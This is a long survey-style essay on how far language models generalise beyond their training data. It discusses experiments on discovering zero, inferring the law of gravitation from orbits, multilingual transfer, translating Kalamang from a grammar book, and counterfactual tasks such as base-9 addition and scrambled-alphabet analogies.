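*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2026) provides the best evidence that small experiments can predict large ones. Earlier experiments, using artificial tasks and models with fewer than 100 million parameters, had predicted which network designs would do better. Those predictions largely held in 64 language models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, trained on one or two trillion tokens of real text.

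The large models also did poorly on a basic reasoning task. Given three birth years and statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", they had to complete a sentence with Bob's year of birth, without writing out any reasoning. Most models did no better than the 33.3% expected from guessing among the three years. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, but most of that advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu added 500 tokens of unrelated text. Standard benchmarks did not reveal this failure, which shows that a model can score well on them without being able to combine two simple facts. The result is weak evidence about frontier models, which are far larger and can reason in writing.

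In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that small experiments have a bad reputation mainly because researchers don't tune them enough. When they tried only 4 combinations of training settings at each model size, they could not see the regular relation between size and performance. With 256 combinations, the relation was accurate, even though they estimated it from models with only 4 to 34 million parameters. But they restrict their argument to research that changes the model and leaves the data alone, and they expect research on data to need other techniques. Their argument therefore doesn't cover most of the evidence about training diversity, which comes from research on data.

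The effects of data can fade as training grows. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) examines training a model on artificial patterns before it sees any natural language. This helps when natural text is scarce, but the benefit shrinks as the amount of text increases. A model's size can also change how it learns a rule. On a 50-symbol version of their pattern task, Li and Webb found that a model with 86 million parameters first reached high accuracy by a statistical method and only much later used the rule, whereas one with half a million parameters learned the rule directly. Their small models developed only part of the mechanism that other researchers had found in large language models.

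The numbers therefore don't transfer to frontier models. Nobody can say whether a frontier model's training data cover the equivalent of a 60° cap or a 150° one, because nobody can place all the tasks people might set on a sphere. The successes do show that neither the transformer architecture nor training by prediction rules out such generalisation, since a small transformer can master weighted sums far outside its training range and follow a rule that its training data never separated from a shortcut. The failures are weaker evidence about large models, since a skill that is missing at one scale may appear at another. The failure on missing ingredients is the one most worth testing on real language, because more examples of the old kind would not have supplied what the models lacked.

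## Concepts missing from the training data: zero and the law of gravitation

In the subspace studies, small transformers could not use an input that had never mattered in training, but nothing in their data showed what it was for. Data can also imply an idea without containing it. For example, sums of the digits 1 to 9 imply a number between 1 and −1, and the paths of the planets imply a law of gravitation. Two experiments tested whether small models form these ideas on their own.

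### Arithmetic without zero

In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) trained language models on 10,000 arithmetic problems in which zero never appeared as a number. Each problem adds or subtracts two to four single digits, as in 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13. The researchers generated problems at random and set aside for testing every one with a 0 on the left-hand side or an answer of exactly 0.

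The symbol 0 still appeared in the training data, in answers such as 10 and 20. The models wrote their answers one digit at a time, and zeros made up 2.5% of the symbols they had to produce in training. Babylonian scribes used a similar mark to distinguish 3,601 (1-0-1 in base 60) from 61 (1-1), but they did not treat it as a number.

A model would count as having discovered zero if it solved the problems held out of training. For 3 − 3 it had to write 0 as the whole answer, and for 2 + 6 + 0 it had to know what adding 0 does. The training problems contained enough information to work out both. Since 3 − 2 is 1 and 3 − 4 is −1, the answer to 3 − 3 must lie between 1 and −1. Problems such as 3 − 3 + 4 = 4 stayed in the training set, so some running totals were zero. The last digits of 10, 11 and 12 also place 0 just before 1.

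Zeng and colleagues also wanted to know whether language helps, since some psychologists think that children use number words as placeholders before they understand them. They trained one model with about 800,000 weights and three with 124 million, the size of OpenAI's GPT-2. Of the three larger models, one had no earlier training, one was first trained on ordinary web text, and one was first trained on web text with the mathematics removed. To remove it, the researchers wrote numbers out as words and discarded any page that still contained digits or symbols, apart from common dates and times. The remaining text could still have included words such as "nothing".

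All four failed. They learned the ordinary problems, but in 50,000 training steps their accuracy on problems with zero showed no sign of improving.

Adding some problems with zero to the training set improved accuracy a lot. With 64 of them, or 0.64% of the training data, the model pretrained on filtered text got more than 60% of the test problems right. With 1,024, it got more than 90%. The model without language pretraining also improved, but more slowly. On average, pretraining reduced the number of examples needed for a given accuracy by 48.5%.

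### What the failure says about fine-tuning

The claim that a new concept requires further training holds up for these models. But Zeng and colleagues did not test whether in-context learning would have been enough, because they mixed what they call "few-shot" examples into the training data instead of putting them in a prompt. The model also went through each of the 64 examples about 160 times, so the added training was larger than the number of examples implies.

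The model's errors give some idea of what went wrong. In one training run, when the right answer was 0, the model answered −1 in 59% of its errors and 1 in another 12%, so it had usually found the right part of the number line. No answer in training began with a 0, and a model that learns this pattern will avoid the correct answer, which is the kind of mistake the interference reading predicts. When 0 was one of the numbers to be added or subtracted, about three quarters of the errors were what the model would have got by treating the 0 as a 4 or a 5. Those digits are in the middle of the range, so they are a reasonable guess for a digit of unknown value.

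Zeng and colleagues then withheld each of the other digits in turn. The models handled digits in the middle of the range most easily and had the most trouble with 0, 1 and 9. In base 8, where the highest digit is 7, the hardest were 0, 1 and 7. Since 9 is no harder a concept than 5, much of the trouble with zero seems to come from its position at the end of the range. The researchers describe zero as a special case, but their results for 9 are evidence against that. They tentatively attribute the pattern to interpolation. The models represented a withheld middle digit much like several of its neighbours, and a digit at the end has fewer neighbours to resemble.

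Two open models with a billion weights, Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-1B, failed the same test. Both were trained on huge amounts of ordinary text, in which zero is common, so Zeng and colleagues gave them new symbols for all the digits and signs. The models failed to connect the arithmetic in their training data with the unfamiliar notation. The GPT-2-sized model trained on unfiltered text also failed. Since models with plenty of exposure to zero fail the test, failing it is weak evidence that a model lacks the concept.

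There is therefore little reason to expect the result to hold for models thousands of times larger. GPT-3 had about 1,400 times as many weights as the main models in this study, while Llama-3.2-1B has only about eight times as many. The models also had to answer straight after the equals sign, whereas a model that writes out its working could first write that taking three from three leaves nothing. Zeng and colleagues name both scale and step-by-step reasoning as limits of their study. Repeating it with a frontier model would mean removing every reference to zero from trillions of words of training data.

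People don't obviously do better than language models at discovering zero on their own. Children learn it from adults. Zeng and colleagues trace its origins to about 1800 BC and its formal definition as a number to the Indian mathematician Brahmagupta in 628 AD, more than 2,400 years later. People do learn faster than language models once somebody explains the idea. A child presumably needs far fewer than 64 problems, each repeated 160 times.

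The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nobody can learn a concept more powerful than the ones they already have, because they would first have to state it as a hypothesis, and their existing concepts can't express it. His argument doesn't explain why the models failed, because the old vocabulary can express zero as "3 − 3".

### Predicting orbits without the law

A model can also do its original task almost perfectly and still lack the concept that explains it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked for this in the motion of planets. In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which was enough to predict its position very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force:

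F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), an account of the study, notes that the same law applies to cannonballs, tides and satellites. A model predicts well if it gets the next position right. To count here as having the concept, it must use masses, distances and forces to learn a new task from a few examples.

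The researchers simulated ten million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the planets' next positions. On new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the planet's last position.

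To extract the force law implied by the model, Vafa and colleagues proceeded in three steps:

1. They fine-tuned the model to output the strength of the gravitational force, using 9,000 systems with one star and one planet, plus two readings from each of 1,000 test systems.
2. They collected its predictions for other moments in the test systems, choosing the ones most similar to the fine-tuning data.
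3. They gave these predictions, with the true masses and distances, to a symbolic regression program. Such a program searches for a short formula that fits the numbers, here by combining operations such as multiplication, sine and exponentiation.

They repeated the last step on five random samples, which they called galaxies, of 1,000 predictions each. A model that relied on Newton's law should have produced m₁m₂/r² each time.

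| Sample | Formula recovered (force is proportional to) |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas leave out distance. As a control, Vafa and colleagues gave a simple statistical method the true masses, positions and velocities. The same search recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions in all five samples, so the search works when the predictions are good enough.

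The model's predictions probably followed no short formula, and the search settled on whatever happened to fit each sample. All five samples came from one fine-tuned model and one set of test systems, so the formulas should not be read as five laws stored in the model. The model still failed to apply Newton's law, but this is a more ordinary failure than storing five different laws would be.

The test was also hard for a reason that has little to do with concepts. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so the model couldn't infer the mass from the positions. The two force readings from each test system were meant to help, since only the distance changes within a system. Vafa and colleagues also trained a second model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move noticeably. The search then returned m₁/exp(r), which is simpler but still wrong, so the missing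 mass can't fully explain the failure.

A broader test supported the same conclusion. The researchers fine-tuned 100 copies of the orbit model, each on 100 examples of a different simple function of a planet's physical state, such as its position and velocity. If the model organised orbits by these quantities, the copies would make similar predictions for similar states. They often made different predictions for similar states and similar predictions for very different ones.

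### Why good prediction is not enough

Training rewards a model only for distinctions that help it predict what comes next. Vafa and colleagues show this with the board game Othello, in which two different boards can allow exactly the same moves, so a model can predict legal moves without telling those boards apart. They trained several kinds of network on lists of moves, and the networks' preferred next move was legal more than 99% of the time. When the researchers fine-tuned one network to reconstruct the board, its reconstruction often had pieces wrong but still allowed the same legal moves as the real board.

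A model can have a concept to a greater or lesser degree, and even a partial version can transfer to new tasks. For example, a transformer that had trained on Othello games was fine-tuned to judge which player had more pieces on the board. It was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from scratch.

A model can predict orbits using ellipses, without learning the law of gravitation. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the original model's failure to learn the law to two design choices. One was how it represented positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol, so at the start of training the model treated neighbouring positions as no more related than distant ones. Liu and colleagues found that the trained model's map of space was still badly distorted. The model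 therefore couldn't measure distance reliably, which it needed to do to find the law of gravitation.

They therefore built transformers that took coordinates as plain numbers, and added noise during training to stop small errors from growing. These models learned Kepler's ellipses but not Newton's forces. The other choice was how far back the model could look. Newton's law gives the acceleration, and over a short time step a standard approximation gives the next position from the last two:

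next ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)²

For example, if a body moves along a line from 10 to 12 and its acceleration is −1 per step squared, its next position is about 24 − 10 − 1 = 13. Restricting a model to two positions prevents it from tracing a long stretch of the curve, which encourages it to calculate the acceleration instead.

Liu and colleagues looked for each kind of quantity in the models' internal activity. A score of 1 means they could calculate the quantity perfectly from that activity with a linear formula.

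| Positions the model can use | Forces (Newton) | Shape of the ellipse (Kepler) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The models with the longer context predicted more accurately, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise. Selecting models by predictive accuracy alone would therefore have favoured the ones without a precise representation of force. Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is "necessary but not sufficient" for understanding a mechanism.

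This is good evidence that transformers can represent forces, but it only partly answers Vafa and colleagues. The new experiments used a simpler simulation in which the star's mass never changed. They also show that the model contains information about force, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model uses such information on a new task. Finally, Liu and colleagues chose a limit of two positions because they already knew what kind of law they wanted, and nobody has that hint when the law is still undiscovered.

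### Larger models that can reason and experiment

Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on three large reasoning models of mid-2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without labelling the numbers as forces. Most of the models' predictions of the force at the other positions were poor. Newton's law appeared many times in the training data of all three models, so they probably failed either to recognise where it applied or to carry out the calculation. In the MIT account, Vafa says that the team was asking whether models have yet moved from prediction to understanding, not whether they ever can.

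In *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, Pavel Panchekha describes a test closer to Kepler's own problem. Panchekha gave ChatGPT Pro simulated observations of a sun and a planet like Mars, disguised as readings from a "nanocircuit". In 67 minutes, the model arrived at circular orbits around the sun, but not elliptical ones. This was a single informal run, and Panchekha concedes that the disguise may have made the task too hard.

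Researchers can also prevent models from reciting Newton's law by changing it. One benchmark, NewtonBench, replaces r² with r^1.5, so doubling the distance cuts the force to about 35% instead of 25%. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), which describes this example, tests models on scientific data and concludes that they can discover some laws, but not reliably. The models often produce a better law than the one they finally choose.

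*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether an agent understands the physics it predicts. It contains 22 simulated worlds with unusual physics, such as forces that reverse direction over time or invisible particles that pull on visible ones. An agent chooses where to place test particles, observes their noisy paths over several rounds, and then submits a written explanation and a program that predicts motion. It passes if its prediction error is below 10% of the normal variation and its explanation scores at least 90% against an expert's marking guide.

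The strongest of eleven models passed about half the worlds, and the models consistently failed where they had to infer something hidden, such as an unseen kind of particle or an extra dimension. The model with the most accurate predictions did not have the best explanations, and it gained less from further experiments. The gap between prediction and explanation that Vafa and colleagues found in a small model therefore also appears in frontier models, though in a milder form. The strongest model still did far better than the orbit model, without any change to its weights. But many of these forces have precedents in physics, so passing shows that an agent can identify an unfamiliar law from evidence, not that it can invent a wholly new concept.

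Some of the failures have more to do with method than with missing concepts. In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) analysed failed attempts by a small Google model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, on NewtonBench and a chemistry benchmark. On NewtonBench, the most common error was a claim that the model's own data didn't support. On both benchmarks, about a quarter of the failures came from keeping a hypothesis after recognising evidence against it. Yu and colleagues built a harness that records each hypothesis with the evidence for and against it, and makes the model review the whole record before submitting an answer. The harness improved results with three models on DiscoverPhysics, NewtonBench and the chemistry benchmark, under the same limits on experiments and without further training.

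## Human languages with little training text

In the experiments so far, researchers created the distance by choosing what to leave out of training. Human languages already differ from one another by varying amounts. Portuguese is closer to Spanish than Hindi is, and the web holds vast amounts of text in some languages and almost none in others. If the distance reading is correct, a model should do worse in languages that are less like the ones it mostly learned from.

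### Family trees inside language models

Rakshit and colleagues measured how similarly twelve language models represent 38 Indo-European languages. They gave each model 7,500 web sentences per language and recorded its internal activity for every token. They picked many random directions in the model's internal space and calculated how much of each language's activity pointed in each direction, which gave every language a profile. They treated two languages as close if their profiles overlapped heavily, and built a family tree by joining the closest languages first and then the closest groups.

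These trees matched well with one that other researchers had built from related words for 170 concepts. XLM-RoBERTa, one of the better models, separated the Germanic, Romance and Indo-Aryan languages, and the models grouped Hindi with Urdu although the two use different scripts. The models also made odd mistakes, such as repeatedly pairing Greek with Welsh.

Rakshit and colleagues compared the trees with performance on XNLI, a multilingual test in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Across eight models, accuracy correlated at 0.81 with how well a model's tree preserved the distances between languages, and at 0.79 with how well it preserved the nesting of smaller groups in larger ones. A stricter measure, which counts only exactly matching groups, correlated with accuracy at 0.38, which could easily be chance with so few models.

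The correlations compare models with one another, which limits their support for the distance reading. They show that models with a more accurate map of the languages tend to have higher overall scores, but not that any model does worse in more distant languages. Rakshit and colleagues cite Shepard's law as motivation, but they fit no curve to accuracy against distance, so their results don't show whether any decline is exponential.

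The amount of training text could also explain the correlation. More text in a language should improve both a model's map and its XNLI score, even if neither affects the other. Two of the models have a mainly English version and a version trained on about 100 languages, and each time the multilingual version matched the reference tree better.

### Distance or amount of text?

The same problem arises when researchers compare languages within one model, because languages similar to English also tend to have a lot of text online. *Multilinguality Does not Make Sense* (2025) found that the amount of pretraining text predicted performance in a language better than syntactic similarity did, and that the two were highly correlated. In *ALEE* (2026), a test of how well models represent sentence meaning, the rank correlation between performance and the amount of web text was 0.77 on one dataset and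 0.73 on another. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026), which asked models questions about the languages themselves, also found that data availability mattered most and that distance from English was a secondary factor.

Lin, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Information Loss in LLMs' Multilingual Translation*, estimated the two effects together. They had GPT-4 translate 1,000 English sentences into 88 languages and back, then scored how similar the result was in meaning to the original, with 1 as the maximum. (As a stand-in for GPT-4's undisclosed training data, they used the word counts for GPT-3.) For a language with an average amount of text, one standard deviation of extra distance from English lowered the score by 0.067. The effect depended on the amount of text:

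effect of distance = −0.067 + 0.055 × text

The amount of text is measured in standard deviations from the average, on a logarithmic scale. Extra distance lowers the score by about 0.012 for a language one standard deviation above average, and by 0.122, ten times as much, for a language one standard deviation below. So distance does the most harm where text is scarce, and plenty of text nearly cancels its effect.

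Controlled training separates the two more cleanly. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, trained models on equal amounts of text from two languages and compared them with models trained on one language alone. A transfer score of zero means the second language neither helped nor hindered learning of the first. The average score was −0.23 for pairs that shared a script and −0.39 for pairs that didn't. Pairs from the same family also scored higher than unrelated pairs. The researchers measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest.

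The distance between languages therefore matters even when the amount of text is fixed. But sharing a script had a larger effect than sharing a language family, and Longpre and colleagues infer that much of the transfer comes from shared fragments of words, which are similar in appearance rather than meaning.

It is also unclear which language to measure distance from. In *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees*, Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026) gave three models and 480 native speakers short comprehension questions in twelve languages. In one item, John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary, and the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy. Native speakers got between 94% and 98% right in every language. GPT-4o got 94% in Spanish and 92% in Catalan, but 82% in English and 59% in Japanese.

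None of the three models did best in English, even though English dominates their training data. Closeness to Spanish predicted accuracy in all three, while closeness to English had a weaker or even opposite effect. The amount of training text can't easily explain why Catalan beat English. Moskvina and colleagues suggest that the way models split text into tokens may suit some languages better than others. The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and had to answer in one word, so the percentages are out of date, but the ranking is hard to explain with any simple measure of distance from most of the training data.

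### Learning Kalamang from a book

Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua, has virtually no presence on the web. In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues created a test in which a model is given material on Kalamang in its prompt and has to translate short sentences between Kalamang and English. *Cartridges* (2025), which uses the same test, lists the material as a comprehensive grammar book, a word list and 375 pairs of sentences. Any improvement comes from in-context learning.

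The usual score, chrF, measures how many short character sequences a translation shares with a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. A useless translation still scores above 0 because unrelated sentences share names and common letter sequences.

*Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) summarises the early results for translation into Kalamang. The best model in the original study scored 45.8 using extracts from the book, because the whole book did not fit in its prompt. A human linguist with the same material scored 57.0. In 2024 Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could fit the entire book in its prompt, scored 59.1.

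The human comparison is less reliable than these figures suggest. "Human level" on this test means the level of one linguist who didn't speak Kalamang and worked from a book. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, point out that a person can also learn from the test sentences while working through them. Each direction had only 50 test sentences, most of them easy. Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, describe the models as having fallen short of the human. The disagreement may come from the choice of measure, since Google also had the human translator rate the translations, including the translator's own.

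Shaw and colleagues repeated the test with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It scored 17.4 with no material and 58.2 with the grammar and the sentence pairs. An increase this large is good evidence against the claim that models need further training to handle new meanings. Kalamang's words and rules were almost certainly absent from the training data or very rare in it, and the prompt made up for much of that. However, most of the concepts, such as "dog", were already familiar from other languages.

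### Explanations and examples

Aycock and colleagues asked which part of the book was responsible. They separated its example sentences and word pairs, all with English translations, from its grammatical explanations, which made up about four fifths of the text. They gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model from the same family as the one that had scored 59.1, and measured the results with chrF++, a version of the score that also takes word order into account.

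| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Whole book, word list and extra sentence pairs | 43.7 | 46.1 |
| The same without the explanations | 40.7 | 46.6 |

Adding the explanations to the examples made no difference to translation into English. It raised the score for translation into Kalamang by 3.6 points, but by only 0.7 when the researchers laid out the examples more clearly. The share of the test vocabulary that appeared in the prompt also predicted the score well. The explanations quote some Kalamang words, so they can help by adding vocabulary even if the model doesn't use what they explain. A small translation model fine-tuned for about an hour on the book's sentence pairs scored 34.2 for translation into Kalamang, almost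 the same as Gemini given the whole book.

Results for other languages are similar. For Guarani, giving Gemini the whole book lowered its score from 26.6 to 22.2, while giving it only the examples lowered the score to 25.8. *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), a study of Manchu, also found that grammar excerpts helped little.

A Kalamang clause from the book shows why examples have an advantage. In *bal se sor-at na*, "the dog ate the fish", *bal* is the dog, *sor* is the fish, *na* is the verb, and *-at* marks the object. A grammar can state the rule for *-at*, but to apply it a model has to find it in a long book, work out which English word is the object, look up the Kalamang word elsewhere and add the ending. The example shows the result, which the model can use as a template. It also provides the word for "fish", which a grammar rule could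 not.

The translation score therefore depends heavily on vocabulary, which makes it an imprecise test of whether a model has understood a rule. Aycock and colleagues added tests where grammar matters more. In one, Gemini had to distinguish real Kalamang sentences from versions with the words rearranged. The best prompt combined the examples with a standardised list of grammatical features of Kalamang and English, such as word order, and beat the examples alone by up to 3 percentage points. The book's own explanations still didn't help. So the model could make some use of a description when the task was about grammar and the description came in a suitable form.

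The results fit a similarity-based account of learning surprisingly well. When Aycock and colleagues gave Gemini only the five most similar sentence pairs for each word it had to translate, it scored 38.9 for translation into Kalamang, using less than a hundredth of the book's text. A model can do this by adapting the nearest example, as the distance reading would predict, except that the example is in the prompt instead of the training data. A sceptic would find it harder to explain learning from a description, because a rule doesn't look like the sentences that follow it.

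### Languages that exist only as rules

Petty and colleagues tested that harder case directly. They generated pairs of invented languages with invented vocabularies, gave a model the complete rules with no example translations, and counted an answer as correct only if every word was right. Each rule covers both languages at once:

VP → ⟨VB NP, NP VB⟩

Under this rule, a verb phrase (VP) is a verb followed by a noun phrase in one language, and a noun phrase followed by a verb in the other. With rules like this for English and Japanese, plus a rule for each word, "I open the box" becomes *watashi wa hako wo akemasu*, with the verb last.

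GPT-5 was nearly perfect on the smallest grammars and shortest sentences. The languages did not exist before the experiment, so this result shows that a model can apply new rules and new word meanings from a description alone. It also weakens Aycock and colleagues' conclusion, at least for newer models and for rules written in a notation much more precise than a reference grammar.

GPT-5's accuracy fell sharply as the grammars grew from a few hundred rules to several thousand, and it also fell for sentences longer than about 20 words. Some of the decline with length comes from scoring whole sentences as right or wrong. A model that gets each word right 98% of the time will get a 20-word sentence right 67% of the time and a 50-word sentence only 36% of the time. GPT-5 mostly chose the wrong word from the right vocabulary, left words untranslated or omitted them, which suggests it had more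 trouble keeping track of words than applying the rules.

Two other comparisons bear directly on distance. Changing the word order of the target language made almost no difference, even when the object came first and the subject last, an order found in fewer than 1% of the world's languages. Changing the script made a large difference. GPT-5 did best with Latin letters, less well with Cyrillic and worse with Hebrew, although the rules were equivalent. When the Hebrew included vowel marks, it got nothing right. A score of zero on even the shortest sentences is suspicious, because computers can store the same marked letter in more than one way and exact matching might count a correct answer as wrong. These results are the reverse of what the claim about new meanings predicts, which is that unfamiliar structure should be harder than unfamiliar appearance.

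### Training a model to use a grammar

Models can also get better at using such material. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) trained small models to translate rare languages with dictionary entries, sentence pairs and grammar excerpts in the prompt. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce the correct translation, with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own reasoning and translation and receives a reward based on the chrF score.

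They then tested a model with 4 billion parameters on Kalamang, Dinka, Wolof, Guarani and Kachin, none of which was in this extra training. Its average score was 18 before the training, 9 after supervised fine-tuning and 27 after reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning did better on the languages in the training set. It taught the model particular languages, while reinforcement learning taught it to look things up, a difference that resembles the one between the specialised and general procedures of the small transformers.

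Examples still mattered more than explanations. On translation into Kalamang, leaving the grammar excerpts out of both training and testing lowered the score by 1.5 points, compared with 7.3 for the sentence pairs and 8.4 for the dictionary.

### Where the strongest models stand

Kalamang scores probably overstate how well a model can learn a language from a book. Shaw and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on Kanuri, which has about 9.7 million speakers but little text online. The test sentences were longer and more natural, such as warnings about garden tools. With a dictionary and 2,001 sentence pairs, the model scored only 19.2, while a linguist with a dictionary and the full grammar scored 19.3.

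Kanuri speakers translated the results back into English, and a judge compared them with back-translations of native speakers' work. On a scale where 100% means the judge had no preference for the native version, GPT-4.1 scored 29% for accuracy and the linguist 27%, a difference well within the margin of error. The linguist had the same kind of books and did no better than the model, so the model's low score is not evidence of a weakness specific to machines.

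*Out of Parameters, Saved by Syntax* (November 2026) states that even frontier models can't translate languages such as Kalamang without help, but for Kalamang it relies on the original study, whose models are now several generations old. GPT-4.1 appears to be the newest large model with a published Kalamang score, and GPT-5 the newest with results on the invented languages, so the best systems of late 2026 may well do better. Kalamang is also becoming less useful as a test of novelty, because its grammar and dictionary are freely available online and a recent model may have trained on both.

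## Familiar tasks with changed rules or changed names

Kalamang's words and grammar are both new to a model, so a mistranslation could come from either. For a more controlled test, researchers can change one thing in a task that models already do well. Some change a rule but keep the words, as in the example of the altered plus sign, while others change only the names. The model still needs much the same reasoning, so a large drop in accuracy suggests that its skill depended on the familiar version.

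### Addition in base 9

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the rules of eleven familiar tasks. Each task has a default version, which follows the conventions assumed in most text, and at least one altered version. For two-digit addition, the default is base 10 and one alteration is base 9, which has no digit 9 and carries at nine instead of ten.

To add 27 and 35 in base 9, we start with the right-hand column, where 7 + 5 makes twelve. That is one nine and three left over, so we write 3 and carry 1. The left-hand column is 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, so the answer is 63. In base 10 it would be 62. Anyone who understands carrying in base 10 has to change only one number in the procedure, from ten to nine.

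GPT-4 was the strongest of the four models in the study. These are some of its scores when the prompt asked it to think step by step:

| Task | Change | Default version | Altered version | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98% | 39% | 90% |
| Predicting what a Python program outputs | Positions in a list count from 1 instead of 0 | 74% | 25% | 91% |
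| Completing a group of cards in the game SET | The rule for the number on the cards is inverted | 100% | 61% | 96% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap starting squares | 88% | 54% | 100% |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows from premises | Premises contradict common sense | 99% | 83% | 97% |

A guess on the chess task is right half the time, so GPT-4 did barely better than guessing once the pieces had moved.

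A model that answers 62 to the base-9 sum may have overlooked the instruction rather than been unable to add in base 9. To check for this, Wu and colleagues asked a much easier question about each altered rule, and the last column shows the results. For base 9, they asked which number comes after a given one. The number after 18 is 20, because 19 doesn't exist in base 9. For the altered Python, they asked for single items from short lists. Item 4 of "qrstu" is "t" if counting starts at 1 and "u" if it starts at 0.

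GPT-4 usually passed these checks, so overlooking the instruction can't explain most of its errors. That explanation is harder to rule out for the weaker models. An early version of Claude passed the base-9 check only 48% of the time and got fewer than 1% of the base-9 sums right.

### Rare rules and remote ones

GPT-4's scores in different number bases depended more on how often a rule occurs in the training text than on how far it is from the usual one. GPT-4 scored 60% in base 8 and 74% in base 16, compared with 39% in base 9 and 57% in base 11. Bases 9 and 11 are closer to base 10, but programmers often use 8 and 16, and hardly anyone uses 9 or 11.

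The size of the change also had some effect. When Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for chord fingerings on guitars with altered tunings, accuracy generally fell as the tuning moved further from the standard one. The exception was drop-D, a popular alternative tuning, on which GPT-4 did best. In another task, Google's PaLM-2 placed objects on a map more accurately when north and south were swapped (95%) than with the default directions (84%), possibly because some plotting software draws its vertical axis upside down.

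Wu and colleagues also put worked base-9 sums in the prompt. With one example GPT-4 got 48% right, with four 80%, and with sixteen 88%. In base 8, a single example was enough for 97%. Sixteen examples closed about four fifths of the gap between base 9 and base 10 without any change to the model's weights, though Wu and colleagues emphasise that a gap remained and that further examples were adding little. GPT-4 could add in base 9, but it didn't do so reliably unless the prompt showed it how. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that a new rule requires further training.

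Some of the skill the model gained from practice with base 10 still didn't transfer to base 16. As the numbers grew from two digits to four, its accuracy fell from 98% to 83% in base 10 and from 74% to 9% in base 16. But models that did better on a default task usually did better on the altered one too, which would be surprising if default scores measured only memory. These results support Wu and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning and reciting coexist in the same model.

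### Scrambled alphabets

A longer dispute concerns letter-string analogies, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised to study how people think. If *a b c d* becomes *a b c e*, what does *i j k l* become? Most people answer *i j k m*. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did better than the average student on most of these problems, and argued that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged from its training.

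Sceptics replied that the web is full of alphabetical sequences. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) therefore used prompts that either gave the alphabet in a new order, with between 2 and 20 letters moved, or replaced the letters with an ordered list of symbols.

Suppose the new alphabet begins *x y l k w b f z t n j*. If *x y l k* becomes *x y l w*, the last letter has moved forward one place, so *b f z t* should become *b f z n*. Someone who reverts to the ordinary alphabet will answer *b f z u*.

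On the simplest problems, people got 75% right across all the alphabets, GPT-3 got 49% and GPT-4 got 45%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models' accuracy fell as the alphabet became stranger, and fell most with the symbols. The models could usually name the letter before or after a given one in the new alphabet, so they could follow its order. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) found the same gradual decline in Llama-3.1 70B, an open model from Meta.

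The human advantage was smaller on harder problems. With one added complication, such as a string in reverse order, people's accuracy dropped to 36% and GPT-4's to 27%. With three complications, both people and GPT-4 did badly on every alphabet, including the normal one.

### What the reply did differently

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) argue that the scrambled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy. To apply a rule such as "two places on", a model has to count to find each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and language models were known to count badly. Webb and colleagues compare this to testing a young child on a puzzle whose instructions are too hard to follow.

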